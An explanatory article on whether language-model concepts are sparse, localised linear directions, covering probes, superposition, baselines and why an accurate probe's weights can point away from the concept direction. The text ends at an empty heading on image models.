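# Are concepts in language model activations sparse, localised directions that linear probes can recover?

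## What would it mean for a concept to be a sparse, localised direction?

The linear representation hypothesis states that a language model represents a concept, such as the Korean language, a sad mood or the Golden Gate Bridge, as a direction in the space of its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of these models, rely on this hypothesis when they look for a concept with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. Some also hope that only a handful of the model's neurons make up the direction, because a person could then point to where the model stores the concept. Writers call such a concept "localised" or "sparse", but they use "sparse" for more than one property, so readers can easily mistake evidence for one property for evidence of another.

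### Activations, neurons and probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the activation. The activation can be treated as a vector, which is a point in a space with one axis, or coordinate, per number. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the layers share one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds the result of its computation back.

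Each layer contains attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on one token at a time and has thousands of hidden units called MLP neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the residual stream. *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition* (Işık, 2026) uses the name "Michael Jordan" as an example, in which one neuron's sum tests for "Michael", another's for "Jordan", and a third's for the full name. A function called ReLU then sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. The block multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's output vector, a fixed list of weights as long as the residual stream, and adds the products back into the stream, which in this example adds "plays basketball".

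Many recent models, Llama and Qwen among them, use a gated neuron called SwiGLU. It takes two weighted sums of its input x, with weights g and u, and multiplies them after passing one through a smooth relative of ReLU:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), where SiLU(z) = z × sigmoid(z).

The number a again multiplies a fixed output vector. Unlike a ReLU neuron's activation, a can be positive or negative, so one gated neuron can either add a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream or subtract one.

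To build a linear probe, a researcher runs the model on texts with known labels ("sad", "not sad"), records the activation x for each text at one layer, and fits a weight vector w and a number b so that

p = sigmoid(w·x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes close to 1 when the concept is present and close to 0 when it is absent. The dot product w·x multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results; the sigmoid squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The probe changes its answer where w·x + b = 0, which is a flat boundary with w perpendicular to it. Nothing in the model changes during any of this. A probe always has a direction, namely w, whether or not the concept has one.

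### Four separate claims

Researchers usually call a concept a "feature", but they have no settled definition of the term. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, the Anthropic paper that made the hypothesis popular, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. They chose to define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. In practice, researchers define a concept by how they label their texts, so different sets of labels can define different concepts under the same name.

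Given a concept, "the model represents it as a sparse, localised direction, and a probe finds it" contains four claims.

**The concept is a direction.** Activations move along the same vector v whenever the concept is present, whatever else the text is about. When several concepts are present at strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, the activation is the sum z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … . The strengths may depend on the text in complicated ways; only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear. Evidence against the claim would be a shift that changes direction with context, or values of a concept that do not lie on a line, such as the days of the week, which form a circle in some models' activations.

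When a linear probe fails, the model may still represent the information linearly, because researchers may have tested for the wrong concept. This happened with a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, as described in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026). Linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when they had to tell black stones from white ones. When they had to tell whether a stone belonged to "me" or to "you", accuracy rose to 99% at one of the middle layers.

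**The direction is localised.** A few coordinates account for most of v's squared length. We can measure this with the effective number of coordinates, (Σvᵢ²)² / Σvᵢ⁴, which equals 1 when only one coordinate is nonzero and d when all d coordinates have equal magnitude. A random direction scores about d/3. If a concept direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions scored near 1,400, it would be no more localised than a random direction, which would count against the claim.

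**The concept is sparsely active** if it is present in only a small share of inputs. *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) gives the example of a feature that is non-zero 1% of the time. We can test this by counting the inputs that contain the concept, but the result depends on which texts we use. Korean, for example, is rare in a general web corpus but present throughout a Korean novel. How often a concept is active does not depend on the shape of v. A "sparse probe" is a probe with few non-zero weights, so "sparse" there refers to localisation rather than to how often the concept occurs.

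**The probe recovers the direction.** The weight vector w points the same way as v. An accurate probe at a wide angle to v would count against this, and such probes are easy to construct. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish a concept's representation vector, which the model adds to its activations, from its probe vector, which reads the concept out. They use "cat" and "happy" as an example. Suppose the vector for "cat" is (1, 0) and the vector for "happy" is (0.6, 0.8), so that the two overlap. A probe for "cat" has to give 1 on the cat vector and 0 on the happy vector, so its weights must be (1, −0.75). These weights measure "cat" without error but point 37 degrees away from the cat vector, because they have to be perpendicular to the happy vector.

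Some of these claims can also be true of a concept without the others. If one neuron were active on every English sentence, "English" could be a localised direction but would not be sparsely active in an English corpus. A bridge mentioned in one text in a million may have a direction that involves every coordinate, which would make it sparse but not localised. A model could place the days of the week on a circle that involves just two neurons, which would make "day of the week" localised, and perhaps rare, but not a single direction. Recovery does require a direction for w to match, but that direction may be distributed and the concept may be common.

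### Localised in which basis?

Localisation belongs to a direction and a set of axes together. In four dimensions, (1, 0, 0, 0) is as localised as a direction can be, and (½, ½, ½, ½), which has the same length, is as distributed as possible. Their effective numbers of coordinates are 1 and 4. Yet the rotation R with rows

½ × (1, 1, 1, 1)
½ × (1, −1, 1, −1)
½ × (1, 1, −1, −1)
½ × (1, −1, −1, 1)

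turns (1, 0, 0, 0) into (½, ½, ½, ½). Suppose a probe with weights w picks out a concept along (1, 0, 0, 0). Rotate every activation, and rotate w as well. Rotations preserve dot products, so (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x, and every text receives exactly the same p as before. Any probe on the rotated data corresponds in this way to a probe on the original data, which means that the best linear classifier has the same accuracy on both. Accuracy alone therefore cannot tell a localised concept from a distributed one. The sum of the absolute weights does change, from 1 to 2, and a training recipe that charges for that sum will treat the two cases differently.

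The same trick works on parts of a real model. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply an invertible transformation M to a model's word embeddings, the vectors it starts with, and M⁻¹ to the weights that read them. This changes the coordinates entirely but leaves the model's computation the same. They say the residual stream is similar, since its architecture gives no reason to expect one axis to differ from any other direction. MLP neurons are different because the activation function acts on each of them separately, so a rotation before that step would change what the network computes. Axes that are special in this sense form a privileged basis. When a model has one, it makes sense to ask whether concepts line up with neurons, although they may not.

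Whether a concept is localised depends on the axes used to describe the activations. A concept may be distributed across the residual stream's dimensions but involve only three MLP neurons, or the reverse. It may also be distributed across both but correspond to a single direction in a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs activations from a large dictionary of learned directions.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

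Even where the axes are special, individual neurons often don't correspond to single concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron like this is called polysemantic. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular.

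A small example has three concepts in a plane, with A in the direction (1, 0), B in the direction (−½, 0.87) and C in the direction (−½, −0.87). The directions are 120 degrees apart, and the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only A is present, at strength 1, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, which leaves the correct strength for each concept. If A and B are both present at strength 1, each reads as 0.5. If all three are present at strength 1, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero. The arrangement therefore works only as long as the concepts rarely occur together, which is why sparse activity matters so much to the theory. Both coordinates are also polysemantic, because all three concepts change the horizontal one and both B and C change the vertical one.

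Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. Their toy network compresses a list of artificial features x into a narrower layer and reconstructs it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions. They gave it five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon have a positive dot product, about 0.31, so each feature slightly interferes with the reconstruction of its neighbours, and a negative b can cancel small amounts of interference. Without the ReLU, the network always kept exactly as many features as it had dimensions. These were tiny networks trained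 on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones.

A space of n dimensions holds only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions a model needs to store m concepts when at most k are present at once. If any decoding method is allowed, on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions suffice. If a linear probe must be able to read each concept, the model needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions, and on the order of k²·log m is enough. When there are enough dimensions for some decoding method but too few for linear probes, every concept can be a direction and the activation can determine which concepts are present, yet linear probes cannot read all of them accurately.

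If a model has more concepts than neurons and stores them all as directions in the neurons' activations (superposition), some neurons must respond to several concepts (polysemanticity). But polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. For example, if four concepts lie along the four columns of the rotation R above, every neuron responds to all four. The concepts are still exactly perpendicular in a four-dimensional space, and rotating back gives each its own axis.

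Bricken and colleagues give a second case, in which no rotation would help. A model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A to D, that never overlap and that each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾·ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training to predict text therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. The team also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and found that the neurons were still polysemantic. Alternatively, a neuron that seems polysemantic might track one coherent thing for which the observer has no word.

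### From distributed patterns to a hypothesis

The argument over whether single neurons stand for concepts is older than language models. *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986), by David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group, argued that a concept is a pattern over many units and that each unit takes part in many concepts. Paul Smolensky's chapter in it, "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", treated the activity of single units and the patterns that stand for concepts as two coordinate systems for the same space. The rotation example is a simple case of this idea. In *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), Smolensky added a reason not to expect each unit to stand for one concept: training specifies a network's inputs and outputs, but not the values of the hidden units in between.

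In the most famous example, from 2013, Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen", as if gender were a direction. The result was less general than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues note that one popular set of word vectors scored 75% on an early test of such analogies and under 30% on a larger one. The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" still spread quickly after *Toy Models of Superposition*. Lee and colleagues count 2 new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

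In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah acknowledged that the 2022 definition, which he co-wrote, conflated two ideas. The first is that each feature is one-dimensional. The second, which Olah considers deeper, is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they add together and scale with intensity. For example, feedback in an informal style is the sum of a vector for feedback and a vector for informality, and if a text is only probably about Monday, the model adds a shorter Monday vector. Under the second idea, a circle of weekdays need not refute the hypothesis, provided that the whole circle adds to other features and shrinks towards zero as the weekday matters less. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) still reports no consensus on the correct formulation.

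Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges both parts of Olah's version using steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its output. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different lengths, and a pair of vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated third. Because Hewitt optimised the vectors for these effects, they show how a model *can* respond to a direction, but are weaker evidence of how it represents the concepts it learned from text. Hewitt replies, fairly, that nobody has a defensible account of which vectors are the natural ones, which is as much a problem for the hypothesis as for its critics.

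Smith separates a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features are directions, from a strong form, in which all of them are. Smith judged the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, but later wrote that the essay's title should have called the strong form wrong. A single counterexample is enough to disprove the strong form if it is taken literally. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a softer wording, "all or the vast majority", which allows a few exceptions but is hard to test because nobody knows how to count a model's concepts. Lee and colleagues observe that no counterexample can disprove the weak form, because it only claims that "some" features are directions, and any feature that isn't one can be excluded.

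The survey addresses this by making the claim about one case at a time. For a given model, layer and set of texts, a concept is linearly represented if some linear map of the activations predicts it with an error below a stated tolerance. This definition is testable, but it describes what a probe can read, not whether the concept is a direction. Seven weekdays arranged on a circle meet the definition, because a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six, yet the survey lists that circle among the counterexamples. The survey has a separate condition for whether the model uses the concept. Intervening on the representation must change the model's output in the way the concept predicts, which a probe cannot establish by reading activations alone.

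## What does a probe's high accuracy show?

Researchers have found what the survey defines as linear representations of many concepts. How much we can learn about language models from these findings depends on how well the same probes would have done without a trained model or with meaningless labels.

### Concepts that probes can read

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), attaching them to the layers of image classifiers. The best-known results for language models came a few years later. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark trained probes on simple true and false statements and concluded that large enough models represent truth linearly. Curt Tigges and colleagues found a direction for positive and negative sentiment in the same year. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark predicted the coordinates of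 places from the activations of Llama-2-70B at the last token of each place's name. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe reached an R² of 0.91 for places around the world, meaning that its predictions accounted for 91% of the variation, according to Pranjal Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which re-examined several of these results. The Othello probes date from the same period.

In *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of texts from 0 to 10, then predicted the ratings from the activations of eight models. On the smallest, Pythia-70M, a linear probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings. A small neural network reached 0.74 and a set of decision trees 0.71, so the nonlinear methods gained almost nothing.

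In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested truth probes on a newer model, Llama-3.3-70B, with more varied data. They wrote or collected five kinds of statements, which were true or false by definition, as matters of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as ethical judgements. For each kind, they fitted a logistic regression probe to activations from layer 33, averaged over each statement's tokens. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. Each probe reached an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of its own kind and also did well on the other four.

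### How much a probe can fit

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a great deal, whether or not there is anything to find. Suppose that m texts give m points in a space of n dimensions and that someone labels each point "yes" or "no". Thomas Cover worked out in the 1960s how many of the 2^m possible labellings a flat boundary can reproduce without a mistake. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) retraces the argument, which adds one point at a time. Take a labelling that some boundary already achieves. The new point falls on one side of that boundary, which gives at least one labelling of the larger set. It gives two if the boundary can pass through the new point without disturbing the others, because a tiny nudge then puts the point on either side. Forcing a boundary through a fixed point uses up one dimension, so the number of achievable labellings L obeys

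L(m + 1, n) = L(m, n) + L(m, n − 1).

For a probe with a bias term b, the solution is

L(m, n) = 2 × [C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, n)],

where C(a, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of a. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives this as the most that any set of points allows. Points reach it when they are in general position, which means that they have no special alignments, such as three points of a plane on one line.

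In a plane, a probe can reproduce all 8 labellings of three points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four, and 32 of the 64 labellings of six. In 4,096 dimensions, it can reproduce every labelling of up to 4,097 points and exactly half the labellings of 8,194. The share it can reproduce drops abruptly around that point, from more than 99.999% at 7,800 points to less than 0.001% at 8,600.

Probing datasets are often smaller than that. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, on 1,116 statements about cities. A perfect score on those statements would mean very little, since a probe of that size can fit random labels. Real activations give a probe somewhat less freedom. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that points outside general position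 allow fewer labellings, and Ying and colleagues found that their data had an effective dimensionality below 100 in a space of 8,192. The remaining directions still count in Cover's argument, but a probe needs very large weights to use them, and a penalty on the weights discourages that.

The usual remedy is to score the probe on texts held out from its training. If the labels were assigned by coin toss, a probe would get about half right on the 478 statements that Poulis and colleagues held out, and it would almost never reach 60%. A high held-out score therefore rules out luck, but not a shortcut that works on both the training and held-out texts, because a random split puts the same words, templates and habits of phrasing in both.

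### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed that a probe can learn meaningless labels and predict them in new sentences. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "dog" might be a preposition everywhere it appeared. No language model could have learned these labels, but a probe can still predict them in new sentences if it can recognise the word from the activation and has memorised that word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

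They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates the transformers in use today. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3% of the real tags and 92.8% of the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. It was barely more accurate on the real tags, and it could have memorised most of the answers. On the second layer, the linear probe's accuracy was slightly lower, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4 points. The higher accuracy on the first layer may therefore only mean that individual words are easier to identify there.

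Pimentel and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that these random labels look nothing like language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so a probe can do no better than memorise each word's tag. A low control score therefore usefully shows that a probe memorises words badly, but it doesn't show that the probe detects grammar. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, preferred to measure how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it.

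Researchers now design random labels to test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main results beat their shuffled-label versions, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, a gap that position alone cannot explain.

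### Untrained networks

A probe can also do well on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio noticed that the layers of an untrained image classifier helped their probes recognise handwritten digits. Random layers scramble their input but preserve information that a probe can use. In an untrained language model, the activations still contain traces of each word, and a word like "terrible" often shows that a film review is negative.

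*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on trained models with probes on 100 copies whose weights are random. For film reviews, probes on BERT, a language model from 2018, did better than guessing at every layer, but the trained model was not statistically distinguishable from the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did better than the random copies. The results were stronger for the coordinates of places. In Pythia-160m, the word embeddings gave an R² of about 0.45 before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, and the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones by the end of the network.

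These are small, old models, but newer ones show a similar effect. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in small groups of a model's raw coordinates. Its method scored 0.80 on Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.61 on the same architecture with random weights, where guessing would give 0.5. The scores were 0.76 and 0.60 for Gemma 3-4B, and 0.84 and 0.68 for Mistral 7B. The random-weight versions therefore reached more than a third of the trained models' margin over guessing, and about half for Mistral.

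The dead salmon comes from a brain-imaging study of 2009. Researchers put the fish in a scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the standard analysis ran a great many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability methods are prone to the same kind of error and cites cases well beyond probes, including sparse autoencoders. It proposes that researchers choose an explicit alternative that lacks the mechanism in question, run the identical analysis on it B times, and compute

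p = (1 + number of runs that match or beat the real score) / (B + 1).

With 100 runs, p can fall no lower than about 0.01.

The choice of alternative determines what the test can show. Randomising the whole network tests whether training mattered, while randomising the layers and keeping the embeddings tests whether the layers added anything. The paper also suggests rotating the activations at random. A rotation leaves accuracy unchanged, so it can't serve as a check on accuracy, but it would be a sensible comparison for testing a claim that a concept lies on a few coordinates.

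The paper acknowledges that outperforming a random network is a low standard. The more serious problem it raises is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same data equally well, and a small p-value doesn't help researchers choose between them. For probes, this means that many different weight vectors may separate the same texts.

### The text without the model

A model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot hold more information about a concept than the text does. What a model can do is make the information easier to extract or add knowledge from its training. Pranjal Garg's re-examination tests for this by training ordinary classifiers on the text alone, mostly on counts of short sequences of letters or words. Their score is the floor. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could get from the full input, which Garg sets to 1 for published studies of language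 models, and the distance between the two is the headroom. A probe's share of it is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of world places, Llama-2-70B (R²) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| Coordinates of New York City places, Llama-2-70B (R²) | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Othello board as black/white/empty, linear probe (accuracy) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
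| Othello board as mine/theirs/empty, linear probe (accuracy) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

Spelling alone predicts location surprisingly well, because many names contain a state, a borough or letters that hint at the place. The world map probe beats this baseline, but the New York probe does not. For Othello, the baseline is a classifier that uses who placed each disc but ignores later flips. The black-and-white probe does worse than this baseline, but the "mine" and "theirs" probe does better, so it must be reading the effect of the flips.

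The control weakened the evidence most for a study that read users' age, gender, education and social class from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. Its main probes scored 0.94 to 0.98, but classifiers that used only the words of the conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations came from models playing users with those attributes and were written to reveal the attributes. Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its users. A better text classifier could also raise any of these baselines, so the shares in the table are approximate.

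Comparing probes with text baselines separates recent results in much the same way. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for sentiment from activations and 0.83 from word counts, which miss the sense of phrases like "not bad". For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found much smaller gaps between probes and text baselines, of 0.03 to 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.01 to 0.03 in Gemma-3-12B. A harder test uses texts whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a query requires and included 220 queries with misleading cues. The probes were 79% accurate on the property that each query disguised, compared with about 62% for the text baselines.

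### New kinds of data

A probe that relies on a quirk of its dataset should fail on data without that quirk. Marks and Tegmark's truth probes pass one demanding test of this sort. Wording alone predicts whether their number comparisons are true with a score of 0.97 to 0.99, so a good probe score on those statements means little. But Garg notes that probes trained on the number comparisons scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, while a text classifier trained on the same data scored 0.49. The probes must have picked up something that the two datasets share beyond their wording.

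The same probes failed when Marks and Tegmark trained them on "larger than" statements and tested them on "smaller than" statements. Accuracy fell to 7% for Llama-2-13B and 55% for Llama-2-70B. A score of 7% is much worse than guessing, because the probe still separates true statements from false ones but labels them the wrong way round. Reversing its answers would make it 93% accurate. It seems to have learned something that goes with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other.

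Poulis and colleagues traced a reversal of this kind through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the first type, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. The early layers seem to encode whether the city and country belong together, which matches truth only in statements without "not". By the middle layers, one probe worked for both types. High held-out accuracy at layer 4 was therefore not enough to establish a truth direction.

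Probes can also transfer poorly to harder statements. A probe trained to check whether exactly two listed cities are in a given country scored 0.57 when the lists grew to five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. Ying and colleagues found a similar gap between kinds of lie, with truth probes scoring only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on a task in which the user expects the model to say false things. A probe trained on every kind of data did well on all of them, so one direction can work for them all, and poor transfer between two datasets doesn't prove that no general direction exists. But that probe was trained on every kind of lie it was tested on, so its score is little evidence of how well it would detect a new kind.

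### From concepts to activations

Two weaknesses remain even when a probe passes all these controls. Scores for different concepts are not comparable, because some concepts are easier to classify. And if two concepts often occur together, a probe for one may be detecting the other. For example, a probe for grammatical category can score very well by recognising individual words, since most words are nearly always used in just one category.

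Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address both with an encoding probe, which reverses the usual direction and predicts the activations from a list of concepts. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) had brought this approach over from neuroscience. They fit a ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty, and measure the share of variance in the activations that it leaves unexplained. They then remove one group of concepts, refit, and see how much the unexplained share grows. If grammar adds nothing to the prediction once the words are included, removing it makes no difference. Every removal is measured by its effect on the same quantity, so the concepts can also be compared on a common scale.

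Encoding probes can give sharply different results from ordinary probes. In wav2vec2, a speech model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, yet speech sounds accounted for more of the activations than the speaker's identity did. After the model was trained further to recognise speakers, an ordinary probe could still identify sounds from the top layers better than chance, but removing sounds from the encoding probe barely changed its fit. In BERT, words explained more of the activations than grammar did, but grammar explained some of what words did not, which counts against the suspicion that grammar probes detect only words.

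The method has limits, most of which Shen and colleagues acknowledge. It controls only for concepts on the list, and it favours concepts described by many numbers over those described by few. A concept can also explain a large share of the variance without being important, since later layers may use a small signal and not a large one.

### Available to a linear reader

If a probe does well on held-out data, outperforms text baselines and probes trained on random labels or untrained networks, and transfers to new kinds of text, it shows that the trained model encodes information about the concept in a form that a weighted sum of activations can extract. That is enough for some purposes, such as flagging false statements, as long as the texts resemble those on which the probe was tested.

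A localised concept and a distributed one can give equally accurate probes, so high accuracy alone does not show where the concept lies. Nor does it show that the model uses the information. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on interpretability describes a hypothetical probe that can tell with 95% accuracy how many vowels a sentence contains. The count would be available in the activations, but the model probably would not use it.

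## Why can an accurate probe point away from the concept?

An accurate probe's weights must respond to the concept and cancel out whatever else varies in the activations. This cancelling can turn the weights far from the concept's direction, as it did for the "cat" probe that had to ignore "happy". In a real model, many other concepts interfere at once, and a researcher usually knows only the overall statistics of that interference. Under a few assumptions, those statistics are enough to calculate the best probe's direction.

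### The best separating direction

Suppose that a model's activations scatter around a mean μ₀ on texts without the concept and around μ₁ on texts with it. Suppose also that both clouds are Gaussian and have the same covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each coordinate varies and how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The concept then moves the whole cloud by

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

and leaves its shape alone. The concept direction is δ, and anyone can estimate it by subtracting one average activation from the other.

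The best classifier compares how probable an activation x is under each cloud. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a quadratic function of x, and because the clouds share Σ, the quadratic parts cancel when we subtract one logarithm from the other. If half the texts contain the concept, the log-odds that x comes from one of them are

(Σ⁻¹δ) · (x − (μ₀ + μ₁)/2).

This has the form w·x + b of a linear probe, with w = Σ⁻¹δ. No classifier can do better on such data, and a logistic regression probe approaches the direction of w as its training set grows. Ronald Fisher described this direction in 1936, and computing it from the means and the covariance is called linear discriminant analysis. w is parallel to δ only when the variation along δ is uncorrelated with the variation in every perpendicular direction.

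Take an example with two coordinates, in which the concept raises the first by 1 and does nothing to the second, so that δ = (1, 0). Both coordinates have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Then Σ has the rows

(1, 0.8)
(0.8, 1)

and Σ⁻¹ has the rows

(1, −0.8) / 0.36
(−0.8, 1) / 0.36.

Multiplying Σ⁻¹ by δ gives w = (2.78, −2.22), which is proportional to (1, −0.8) and lies 39 degrees from δ.

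The second coordinate has the same mean with or without the concept, and a probe that used it alone would be right half the time. But it shares most of the first coordinate's noise, so subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate from the first cancels much of that noise. Along δ, the two means are 1 apart and the standard deviation is 1. A threshold halfway between the means is half a standard deviation from each, which gives an accuracy of 69%. Along (1, −0.8), the means are still 1 apart, but the variance falls to 1 − 2(0.8)(0.8) + 0.8² = 0.36 and the standard deviation to 0.6. The threshold is now 0.83 standard deviations from each mean, which raises accuracy to 80% and AUROC from 0.76 to 0.88.

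Real activations don't fit these assumptions exactly. If the two covariances differ, for instance, the best boundary is curved. The Gaussian assumption is more reasonable than it may seem, because a probe uses only a weighted sum of the coordinates. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) found in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* that such sums are largely Gaussian within each class of language model activations.

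Garg and colleagues calculated that when a model stores too many concepts in superposition, linear probes cannot read all of them accurately. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that recovering the concepts then requires a nonlinear method that looks for a sparse solution.

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists ran into this problem first. In brain imaging, they often read a classifier's weights as a map of the brain regions involved in a task. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a surgeon who trusted such a map could cut in the wrong place. In one of their examples, only the first of two channels differs between the classes, yet the best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). The channel with no information about the class gets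 twice as much weight, and the weight vector points 63 degrees away from δ.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a "filter" and the direction in which the signal appears in the data a "pattern". To turn one into the other, they multiply by the covariance:

pattern = Σw / (variance of w·x).

The division changes only the length. In the two-coordinate example, Σ times (1, −0.8) is (1 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.36, 0), which points along δ again. The covariance of all the activations also recovers the direction of δ, because it differs from the covariance within each class only by a multiple of δδᵀ, which adds a multiple of δ to the result.

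A perfectly trained probe can make a localised concept look distributed, or a distributed one look localised, even without any effect from the penalty or the optimiser. The concept in the example lies on a single coordinate, so its effective number of coordinates is 1, but the best probe for it has weights (1, −0.8) and an effective number of 1.9 out of a possible 2. If the concept instead moves both coordinates, with δ = (1, 0.8) and the same Σ, the best probe is proportional to (1, 0) and ignores the second coordinate.

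Haufe and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with 64 channels arranged in a square. The signal appeared in two corners, and a much stronger distractor appeared in one of the same corners and in a third. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each and trained logistic regression on them. The weights correlated with the signal's true pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76, depending on the penalty, and were consistently large in the corner that contained only the distractor. Multiplying the weights by the covariance raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99. Brain researchers still use this conversion. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it because raw weights are often large at sources that have no relevant signal but share noise with sources that do.

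For a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is exactly proportional to the difference of means, so the conversion adds no information beyond that difference. The conversion is more useful for probes trained in other ways, or when someone has a probe but not its labels. The result also depends on the probe, because if the probe's output still contains noise from a distractor, the distractor's channels will appear in the pattern.

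### Concept vectors in image models

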